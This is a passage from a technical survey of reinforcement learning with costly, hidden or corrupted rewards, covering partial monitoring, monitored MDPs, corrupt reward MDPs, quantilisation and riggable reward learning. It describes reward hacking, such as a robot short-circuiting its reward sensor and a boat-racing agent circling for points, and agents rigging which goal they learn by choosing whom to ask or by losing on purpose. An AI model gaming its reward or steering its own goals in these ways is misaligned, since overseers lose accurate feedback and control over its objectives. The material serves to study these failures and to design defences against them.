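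Regret in these games is the loss compared with the best single action in hindsight. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) showed that for games with two outcomes, apart from some degenerate cases, the worst-case regret can grow in only four ways. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games. Their example is a spam filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam" and incurs a loss of 1 for each mistake. It gets no feedback on these guesses, but it can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals whether the message was spam.

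| Class | Worst-case regret over $n$ rounds | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | about $n^{1/2}$ | $c$ is at most ½ |
| Hard | about $n^{2/3}$ | $c$ is above ½ |
| Hopeless | proportional to $n$ | There is no "don't know" option |

The threshold is ½ because a guess is wrong half the time when half the messages are spam. If the loss for answering "don't know" is below ½, that is the best answer for such a mix, and the filter also gets the information. If the loss is above ½, "don't know" is never the best answer, so the filter does worse than its best guess every time it asks. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) similarly distinguishes easy games from hard ones by whether the price of information is small or heavy.

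In active reinforcement learning, taking an action with a query always earns $c$ less reward than taking the same action without one. Querying is therefore never the best choice in itself, which makes the problem hard however small $c$ is.

A rough calculation shows where the two powers of $n$ come from. Suppose two tasks differ by a small amount $\Delta$ in average reward, and individual rewards are noisy. It takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell which task is better. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between actions and sees every reward for free, an observation costs at most $\Delta$, the loss from trying the worse task. The observations together cost about $1/\Delta$. If each one costs $c$ instead, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. The agent could also skip the observations and guess, which loses about $\Delta n$. The worst gap is the one at which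 learning and guessing are equally costly:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta} = \Delta n \ \Rightarrow\ \text{regret} \approx n^{1/2}, \qquad\qquad \frac{c}{\Delta^2} = \Delta n \ \Rightarrow\ \text{regret} \approx c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$$

Over a million rounds with $c = 1$, these are about 1,000 and 10,000. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ and give one that matches it. The cube root in Kosoy's bound comes from the same kind of trade-off, since $n^{2/3}$ in total is $n^{-1/3}$ per round. The two-task example is far easier than this worst case because the gap is 1 and there is no noise.

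The $n^{2/3}$ rate applies when the gap is the worst possible for the number of rounds, or when an adversary keeps changing the rewards. If the gap is fixed, the agent eventually becomes confident about which action is best and needs few further queries. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as $n^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary and only as $\log n$ when average rewards stay fixed. The paper studies a somewhat different problem, in which the best action depends on a visible context, such as which user is visiting a website, and the agent can also pay to see the rewards of actions it did not take.

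### Deciding when to query

Under two popular exploration methods, an agent has no reason to query. An optimistic agent picks the most favourable world that fits its data and acts as well as possible in it. An agent using Thompson sampling, the idea behind the posterior sampling described earlier, draws a world at random according to its current probability and does the same. Schulze and Evans explain that both methods fail here because they plan as if one world were certainly true, and an agent that already knows the world gains nothing from a query.

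In the two-task example, an agent that samples $w_A$ plans to choose task A 100 times, for a total of 100. Adding a query would lower the total to $100 - c$. The same happens if it samples $w_B$. The query is valuable only to an agent that considers both worlds when it plans, because otherwise the answer can't change what it does.

Standard Q-learning has a related problem. It learns a value for each action, and an action with a query is always worth $c$ less than the same action without one, so the agent learns to stop querying.

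An agent that compares the cost of one more query with its immediate benefit does better but tends to stop querying too early. Suppose task A has succeeded in 8 of 10 observed rounds and task B in 5 of 10. No single further observation can put B ahead, so the agent sees no benefit in another query, even though twenty more observations of B might well put it ahead.

An exact solution has to consider every possible sequence of answers. For $K$ actions whose rewards are 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues put the number of situations to work through on the order of $n^{2K}$. With six actions and 10,000 rounds that is $10^{48}$. They propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic, which queries only if

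$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}_n(\hat\imath)$$

Here $\hat m$ is an estimate of how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best action level with the best. The right-hand side contains a tuning constant $\alpha$ times the regret the agent expects if it plays its current favourite $\hat\imath$ in all remaining rounds. Once the inequality fails, the agent commits to $\hat\imath$ and never queries again.

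At the start of the two-task example, the tasks look equally good, so $\hat m$ is at its minimum of 1. Committing to either task has an expected regret of 50. Under the rule with $\alpha = 1$, the agent queries if $c$ is below 50, which is close to the exact threshold of 49.5. After the answer, the expected regret of committing is 0, so the agent stops querying.

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule on bandit problems with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50. The rule never quite beat the best competing method, but it did reasonably well at both costs, while methods that ignored the cost sometimes did badly. In a problem with six actions, it had slightly lower average regret than a stopping time fixed in advance and was much less sensitive to its tuning constant.

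### Which rewards are worth knowing

When actions also change the state, the agent must decide which rewards to observe as well as how many. Some rewards don't affect any decision. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being in that position adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, and observing it would be a waste.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems in which only one state offers a choice. In "Late Fork" the choice comes after a series of forced moves, and the agent should query only at the choice. In "Early Fork" the choice comes at the start and determines which rewards follow, so every reward matters and the agent should query everywhere. The agent always sees the states, so it can learn how its actions change them without querying. Sometimes it should do this first and use what it learns to choose its queries.

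Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing the reward $R(s,a)$ by comparing two agents, one that knows it and one that doesn't:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi_{\text{inf}}) - V(\pi_{\text{ign}})\right]$$

The average is over the worlds the agent considers possible, and $\pi_{\text{inf}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ign}}$ are the policies of the informed and the ignorant agent. When every policy collects the reward, the two policies are the same and the VOI is 0. The algorithm queries each state and action up to $k \cdot E \cdot \mathrm{VOI}/c$ times, where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ is a tuning constant. In an environment with many unavoidable states, the algorithm worked better than querying everything equally often. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it queried too much and did worse than a simpler method, which simulated different numbers of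 queries per state and used whichever number performed best.

The formula values each reward separately and assumes that the agent will learn nothing more afterwards. Schulze and Evans instead treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. A query is then an ordinary action that costs $c$ and moves the agent to a state in which it knows more. A planner can work out how much better the agent will do from there. Schulze and Evans search for good plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures.

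An existing algorithm of this kind, BAMCP, finds the best plan if it runs enough simulations, but in practice it queried far too little. Its simulations relied on a simple learned policy for distant moves, and that policy learned only from real queries. Early on there were few real queries, so the simulated agent made poor use of the rewards it observed. Queries therefore looked worthless, and the real agent made none. Schulze and Evans broke this cycle by letting the simple policy also learn within each simulation. They also averaged several simulations before deciding which actions to explore further. The new version, BAMCP++, was close to optimal on small problems, and on larger ones it did better than Q-learning with rules of thumb for querying.

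### Monitored Markov decision processes

Active reinforcement learning assumes that a query always works and always costs the same. The household robot described earlier has neither guarantee. Its owner may be out, or it may have to move to a room with a working sensor first. Parisi and colleagues model such cases by adding a monitor with its own states and actions. A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, consists of

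$$(S^e, A^e, P^e, R^e) \quad\text{and}\quad (S^m, A^m, P^m, R^m), \quad\text{plus a monitor function } \mathcal{M} \text{ and a discount factor } \gamma$$

The parts marked $e$ are the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, called the environment, and the parts marked $m$ are the monitor's equivalents. A monitor state might record whether a sensor is on or where the owner is, and a monitor action might be a request for feedback. Actions in the environment can also affect the monitor's state, for example when the agent presses a button on the wall. Monitor rewards are usually negative, such as a penalty for each step with the sensor on.

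In each step the environment generates a true reward $r^e_t$, and the monitor function $\mathcal{M}$ determines what the agent sees:

$$\hat r^e_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t), \qquad \hat r^e_t \in \mathbb{R} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The agent always sees the monitor reward $r^m_t$. It aims to maximise $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}(r^e_t + r^m_t)$, where $r^e_t$ is the true environment reward, not the version the monitor shows. Active reinforcement learning is the special case with a single monitor state, two monitor actions ("ask" and "don't ask") and a monitor reward of $-c$ for asking.

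The true reward depends on the state and action in the environment but not on the monitor, so the robot can apply what it learns from a watched spill to unwatched ones. An agent that treated "spill while watched" and "spill while unwatched" as unrelated events could never learn the value of an unwatched spill.

The definition of the best policy doesn't depend on the monitor function, so a best policy always exists. Parisi and colleagues give three conditions under which the agent can learn it in problems with finitely many states and actions.

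- The process is ergodic: the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- The monitor is ergodic: for every state and action in the environment, an agent that explores forever will keep seeing the reward.
- The monitor is truthful: it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The proof uses a simple algorithm in which the agent keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action. The agent runs Q-learning, but takes the environment reward from the table whether or not it saw the reward on that step. Under the three conditions it sees every reward infinitely often, so the averages approach the true values. The problem then becomes an ordinary MDP with known rewards, for which Q-learning converges if the agent explores less and less but never stops. The conditions are sufficient, but Parisi and colleagues suggest that some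 may not be necessary.

### Filling in the missing rewards

In the three-by-three grid described earlier, Q-learning failed both when it treated unseen rewards (⊥) as 0 and when it skipped the steps where they occurred. Parisi and colleagues also tried learning two separate value tables, one for environment rewards and one for monitoring penalties. This worked in the versions of the grid where the agent asked for feedback, but failed where a button switched monitoring on and off.

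One variant chose the action with the highest sum of the two values. In the top-left cell with monitoring on, the action with the highest value in the environment table was going down, along the safe path. In the fee table it was going right across the penalty cells, because this ended the episode sooner and stopped the fees. Walking into the wall had the highest sum, so the agent did that instead. Another variant, which gave priority to the environment table, never switched the monitor off because pressing the button brought no environment reward.

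An agent using the table of average rewards from the proof learned the best policy in all three versions of the grid, in all 100 repetitions. Because the table took time to fill, an agent that saw every reward learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy. Parisi and colleagues found a larger gap with more complicated monitors.

How long the table takes to fill depends on how often the monitor shows the reward. Suppose that in the two-task example the agent can pay 0.2 in any round for monitoring, but each payment has only a 0.05 chance of revealing the reward. The agent then needs about $1/0.05 = 20$ rounds on average to see its first reward. Until then it picks the wrong task half the time, which loses about 10 units of reward, and it pays about 4 in fees. That leaves an expected total of about 86, compared with 50 without monitoring. With $k$ rounds left, seeing the reward would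 gain the agent an average of half a unit in each of the $k-1$ later rounds, so paying makes sense only if $0.05 \times (k-1)/2$ is more than 0.2. If the agent has still not seen a reward with nine rounds left, it should stop paying for monitoring.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

An agent can fill in its reward table only if it visits the places where it can see rewards. An optimistic agent doesn't go there, as the earlier example of the button and the two coins showed. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the source of that example, proposes Directed Exploration-Exploitation, which decides where to explore without using any estimate of reward.

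At each step the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, $(s^G, a^G)$, and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(s^G, a^G)}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times it has tried that combination by step $t$. If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for $(s^G, a^G)$. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, an agent at step one million would keep exploring until it had tried everything at least 14 times. In the coin example it has to press the button sooner or later, whatever it believes about the coins.

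To reach its target quickly, the agent learns a "successor function" for each state-action pair. This function predicts how often the agent will visit that pair in future, with later visits counting for less. The agent can learn it by Q-learning with an artificial reward of 1 for each visit to the pair. The agent can always observe this reward, because it depends only on the agent's state and action.

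Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove that the share of time spent exploring falls to zero while the number of visits to every combination grows without limit. The expected share up to step $t$ is less than

$$\frac{C D}{t}\left(1 + \frac{\log t}{b}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of combinations of state and action, $b$ is the threshold, and $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps needed to reach any target from any state. A finite $D$ requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other. As in Kosoy's theorem, there must be no traps.

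They compared the method with five others on small grids and chains, using monitors of increasing difficulty. One monitor hid half of the nonzero rewards at random. The rest required the agent to ask for feedback, press a button, find the one expert who was available, or take a series of penalized actions in the right order. Only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs with every monitor. Optimistic Q-learning did best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but it settled on poor policies once half the nonzero rewards were hidden.

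### Rewards that never appear

If the monitor never shows some reward, even endless exploration may not be enough. Parisi and colleagues call two Mon-MDPs indistinguishable if they look the same to the agent whatever it does, like the pairs of worlds in the previous section.

A problem is solvable if one policy is optimal in every problem the agent can't distinguish from it. At the other extreme, a problem is hopeless if the agent can't distinguish it from any other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, for instance because the monitor always returns ⊥.

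Many problems lie between these extremes. For example, a grid might have a visible goal worth 1 and one cell whose reward the agent never sees. The agent should cross that cell if it is worth 1 and go around it if it is worth −1, so no policy is best in both cases. But a policy that goes around the cell to the goal is clearly better than one that never reaches the goal and collects only zeros.

For such cases, Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that does best in the worst of the indistinguishable problems:

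$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{m' \in [m]}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, m'\right]$$

where $[m]$ is the set of problems indistinguishable from $m$. This is the minimax-optimal policy. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that the worst problem in the set is easy to describe: every reward that never appears has the lowest value possible. In their example an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which could be a snake or a treasure chest. It assumes a snake and takes the gold. If there was a chest, it misses out and never finds out.

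This rule ignores anything the agent knows about how rewards are related. In the two-task example without evidence, alternating guarantees 50 because the agent knows that one task is worth 1. If the agent treats the two rewards as separate unknowns, the worst case is that both tasks are worth 0. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to alternate.

### An algorithm that looks first and then assumes the worst

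Parisi and colleagues proposed the minimax rule but gave no algorithm for it. Kazemipour and colleagues provide one by extending MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), an earlier method for ordinary MDPs. MBIE-EB estimates the average rewards and transition probabilities from experience. It adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to each estimated reward, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and then computes the best policy for the resulting rewards. The bonus leads the agent to try actions it knows little about, and shrinks as it tries them.

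The extension, Monitored MBIE-EB, gives each unknown part of the problem its own bonus:

$$\tilde R = \left(\bar R^e + \frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{n_e}}\right) + \left(\bar R^m + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{n_m}}\right) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$\bar R^e$ and $\bar R^m$ are the average environment and monitor rewards so far. The agent has tried the current combination of environment and monitor states and actions $n$ times, and the monitor's part of it $n_m$ times. The count for the environment's part, $n_e$, goes up only when the agent sees the environment reward.

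With these bonuses alone, a reward the agent never sees would keep its large bonus forever, and the agent would keep going back for it. The algorithm therefore replaces the estimated environment reward and its bonus with the lowest possible reward, $r^e_{\min}$, until the agent has seen the reward at least once. But the agent would then avoid every reward it hasn't seen yet, including those it could see if it tried.

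To prevent this, the algorithm sets aside some "observe" episodes. In these, the agent ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it has never seen, using the artificial reward

$$\tilde R_{\text{obs}} = u + \frac{\beta^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\beta^{\text{KL}}/n} & \text{if } n_e = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent has tried $n$ times to observe a reward and never seen it, $u$ is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal it. With $\beta^{\text{KL}} = 3$, $u$ is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives lower priority to observing rewards that never appear. In the remaining "optimize" episodes, it follows the best policy under the pessimistic rewards.

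Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{C H}{\rho\,\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5}\right)$$

steps. $C$ is again the number of combinations of state and action, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which a visible reward appears, leaving out those that never do. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including the dependence on $\delta$. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.05, the bound becomes 20 times larger, just as the average wait in the two-task example grows from 1 round to 20. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a simpler bandit problem, which shows that the factor $1/\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

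The other factors make the bound far too large to use for planning. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the term $(1-\gamma)^5$ alone contributes a factor of ten billion. In the theory, all the observe episodes come at the start of training. Kazemipour and colleagues instead spread them out in their experiments, so that the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. They also tuned the bonuses by hand for each environment.

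One test used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. A button turned on monitoring, which subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden cells, go to the chest and switch monitoring off. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept walking through the hidden cells because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never received observations that could correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also have learned to avoid these cells if its initial guesses had been pessimistic.

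When monitoring showed rewards only 5% of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB learned much more slowly but still found the minimax-optimal policy. An agent that knew from the start how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

The hidden cells in this grid were as bad as Monitored MBIE-EB assumed, so the test shows only the benefit of pessimism. If the cells had held a large reward, the algorithm would still have avoided them and missed it.

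### Guessing hidden rewards from similar situations

All of these algorithms learn the reward of each state and action separately. People rarely learn this way, and someone who has learned to water the plants in one room can usually water those in the next without feedback. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, tests whether an agent can do the same by replacing the reward table with a neural network that predicts rewards from a description of the situation.

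The agent waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The grid has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many to store in a table. In one experiment, the agent saw its rewards only in the left half of the grid, but it still learned to water the plants in the right half almost as well as those in the left.

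This problem is unsolvable by the earlier definition, because no observation rules out a world in which watering plants on the right is harmful. The network still succeeded because it predicts similar rewards for situations that look similar. This tendency acted as a prior, and it was correct in this room.

The same tendency can also mislead the agent. Mohammedalamen and Bowling next put four cacti in the right half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The agent never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different. To measure such overgeneralisation, the researchers divide the network's mean squared error on unseen rewards by its error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the first room and over two billion in the room with cacti. If the network predicts 1 for watering a cactus, the squared error is only 4, so the second ratio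 is huge mainly because the network had almost no error on the rewards it saw.

To make the agent more cautious, the method trains 500 networks from different random starting points. Their outputs should be similar where they have data and may differ elsewhere. At each step of training the policy, the method samples $N$ of the networks and improves the policy's average performance under the $k$ that give it the lowest scores. Making $k$ smaller relative to $N$ makes the agent more cautious.

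In the final test, the agent could learn about both plants and cacti in the left half, but the right half also contained kinds of plant it had never seen. With a single network, the agent watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants on the left. Its description was the exact opposite of a cactus's, so the network apparently rated it as an especially good plant. Using the lowest estimate from ten networks cut this watering to about a fifth of that rate, while the agent watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

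This works only where the networks disagree. Two of the new kinds of plant got no water under any of the policies. If they had needed it, the agent would never have found out, because no reward for watering them ever appeared.

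## Reward signals that may be false or that the agent can influence

The algorithms for monitored MDPs rely on a truthful monitor, meaning that any reward the agent sees is correct. Real signals often don't meet this condition. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. The paper also cites a real case, in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

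Random noise does less harm than a consistent error because it averages out over many readings. The sensor in the shower reads too high every time, so an agent that seeks high readings will go where the sensor is wrong.

### Corrupt reward MDPs

Everitt and colleagues model the problem by adding a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP. In a corrupt reward MDP, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

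$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$C_s$ maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. Regret depends only on the true reward, so a high reading does not reduce regret by itself.

Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of worlds that the agent considers possible, and let $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ in the worst of them. If $\mathcal M$ includes every reward function and every corruption function, the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards states that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

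$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi)$$

Even the best policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The proof uses the earlier argument from indistinguishable worlds, pairing each world whose true reward is $\dot R$ with one whose true reward is $1 - \dot R$ and whose corruption function produces the same observed rewards.

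In the two-task example with a sensor that may be wired backwards, the worst policy can lose all 100 units of reward. An agent that ignores the readings and tosses a coin in each round loses 50 on average, whichever way the sensor is wired.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a good prior can still help, as in the earlier examples.

### Why it is not enough to treat the signal as evidence

To rule out such extreme cases, Everitt and colleagues limit the corruption. Some states may be safe, meaning that the agent knows its readings there are correct, as they might be when the robot is in the lab. Of the remaining "risky" states, at most $q$ are corrupt. They make the task easier still by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. The last assumption means that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a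 share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more.

Consider two agents in this setting. One maximises its readings. The other is a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence about it, so it has no interest in a high reading for its own sake. One might expect the Bayesian agent to do much better. But for any $q$ above 1 there are sets of worlds that meet all these assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step, in the long run, of

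$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $|S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. This is close to 1, the highest regret possible.

An example with five rooms shows why. Their readings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and at most two of these are false. The first agent goes to the room that reads 1. In one possible world, that room is worth 0.2 and the room that reads 0.2 is worth 1, so the agent loses 0.8 on every step, which is $1 - 1/5$. The Bayesian agent might distrust a perfect reading and settle in the room that reads 0.8. But in another possible world, that room is worth 0.2 and the room that reads 0.2 is worth 1. Once an agent has seen all five readings, revisiting the rooms only produces the same readings again, whichever room it prefers.

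The result for the Bayesian agent requires a prior that leaves the agent preferring one state to all others, as nearly all priors do. The result also describes performance in the worst world in the set. Averaged over its own prior, the Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could. Its weakness is that it lacks data about which readings to trust.

### Readings of one state taken from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state. The agent therefore gets every reading of the shower's reward from the sensor that fails there, and it has no other reading to check against.

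With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about the reward of a state while it is in a different state. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask somebody there whether standing in the shower is useful. In the formal model, an agent in state $s$ sees the name of a randomly chosen state $s'$ and a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of its reward. The reading may be blank. A state is corrupt if readings taken there can be false.

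Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, where each true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below lists the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ in that order, with a dash for a blank.

| | Readings taken in $s_1$ | Readings taken in $s_2$ | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

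With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 0) if $s_2$ is corrupt or (1, 1) if $s_1$ is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would mean that both states had produced a false reading.

Background knowledge can also sometimes let the agent identify the true rewards when a reading may be false. In the two-task example, the agent knows that exactly one task is valuable, which excludes (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ordinary readings of 0 for one task and 1 for the other then identify the valuable task, provided that at most one of them can be false.

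For the general case, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can reach every state and if, for each state $s'$, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt and the agent has readings from five, at least three readings are correct and therefore agree. Once a Bayesian agent can learn the true rewards this way, its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

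The proof uses an agent that explores at random until it has seen enough readings, which takes an expected time of at most $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states, and $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With 100 states, four actions and $D = 10$, the bound is more than $10^{19}$ steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but a practical agent would have to explore more efficiently.

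Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if no state can be corrupt, because each state has only one observer. Stories about good and bad behaviour do better, because a story can describe almost any situation and the agent can hear it almost anywhere. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person can evaluate situations for the agent while it is safely in the lab. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because what a person does in one state mainly gives information about nearby states.

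This assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the reading, but an evaluator's mistaken belief is the same everywhere. If the robot's owner wrongly thinks that bleach is good for a wooden floor, the owner will praise bleaching the floor in the kitchen, the hall and the lab, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. A collection of stories with a consistent bias has the same problem. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors need different assumptions, and that without any assumptions their No Free Lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too.

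### Choosing at random among high readings

An agent that has only ordinary readings can still limit the damage by not insisting on the highest one. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Under the assumptions above, and with $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, its long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

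Suppose there are 1,000 rooms and one false reading. Then $\delta$ is about 0.97, and at least 32 rooms qualify. Even if the falsely rated room is among them, the agent has about a 3% chance of choosing it. It can therefore expect a true reward of at least $0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 0.94$ per step. An agent that always takes the highest reading could end up in the falsely rated room and earn nothing.

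Quantilising works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 cells. One corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, goal cells had a reward of 0.9, and the other cells had a reward of 0.1. With four goal cells, a quantilising agent with $\delta = 0.8$ had an average true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With one goal cell, the quantilising agent's average fell to 0.05, though it was 0.38 with $\delta = 0.2$. The results varied widely from run to run.

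In most real tasks, the agent cannot earn reward by staying in one state, so it must choose among policies instead of states. The version of the method for these tasks evaluates every possible policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### When the agent can influence what it is taught

A different problem arises when an agent's actions affect which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. The paper describes the learning process as a rule that gives the probability $P(R \mid h)$ of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

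The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, while becoming a doctor is hard and brings a reward of 1 if medicine is the right goal. The child will accept the first answer it gets. It already knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother to get the reward of 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing new from her answer, and it has in effect chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

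Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, since $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's, but the child asks the mother in order to be judged by the easier standard.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. Formally, the expected reward function

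$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must remain true at every later point in the process. Otherwise the process is riggable. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the child's. With any riggable process, there is some way of reassigning the reward functions to the possible answers that would lead the agent to make one.

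The two-task example shows how much true reward the agent can lose. Suppose task B requires effort that subtracts 0.4 from the reward each round, and the agent's owner knows which task is valuable. If the agent asks a neutral question and follows the answer, it earns 100 in world $w_A$ and 60 in world $w_B$, or 80 on average. Suppose it can also ask a leading question, to which the owner always answers "A". An agent that treats the answer as the definition of its goal expects 100 from the leading question, so it prefers that one. Its true reward is then 100 in $w_A$ and 0 in $w_B$, an average of 50, which it could also have earned by doing task A without asking.

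An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the reward is for a white win with probability one half and for a black win with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

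A stronger condition excludes this case. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world $w$, which the agent's actions may reveal but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_w P(R \mid w)\, P(w \mid h)$$

If the child knew that its parents agreed but not what they thought, its learning process would be uninfluenceable, and asking either parent would be ordinary learning.

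Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer fixes a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Writing the note doesn't help if the agent is instead told to maximise what would have been written if nobody had switched it on.

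They tested this on a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default policy was to ask the mother. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking them, which left its reward function undecided between the careers, and took the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The agent with the default policy went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another version, all four combinations of answers were equally likely. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for the other agent. These scores treat the mother's answer as the true reward, so they don't show that the default policy was a good choice.

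That choice matters because an uninfluenceable process leaves little room for later correction. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

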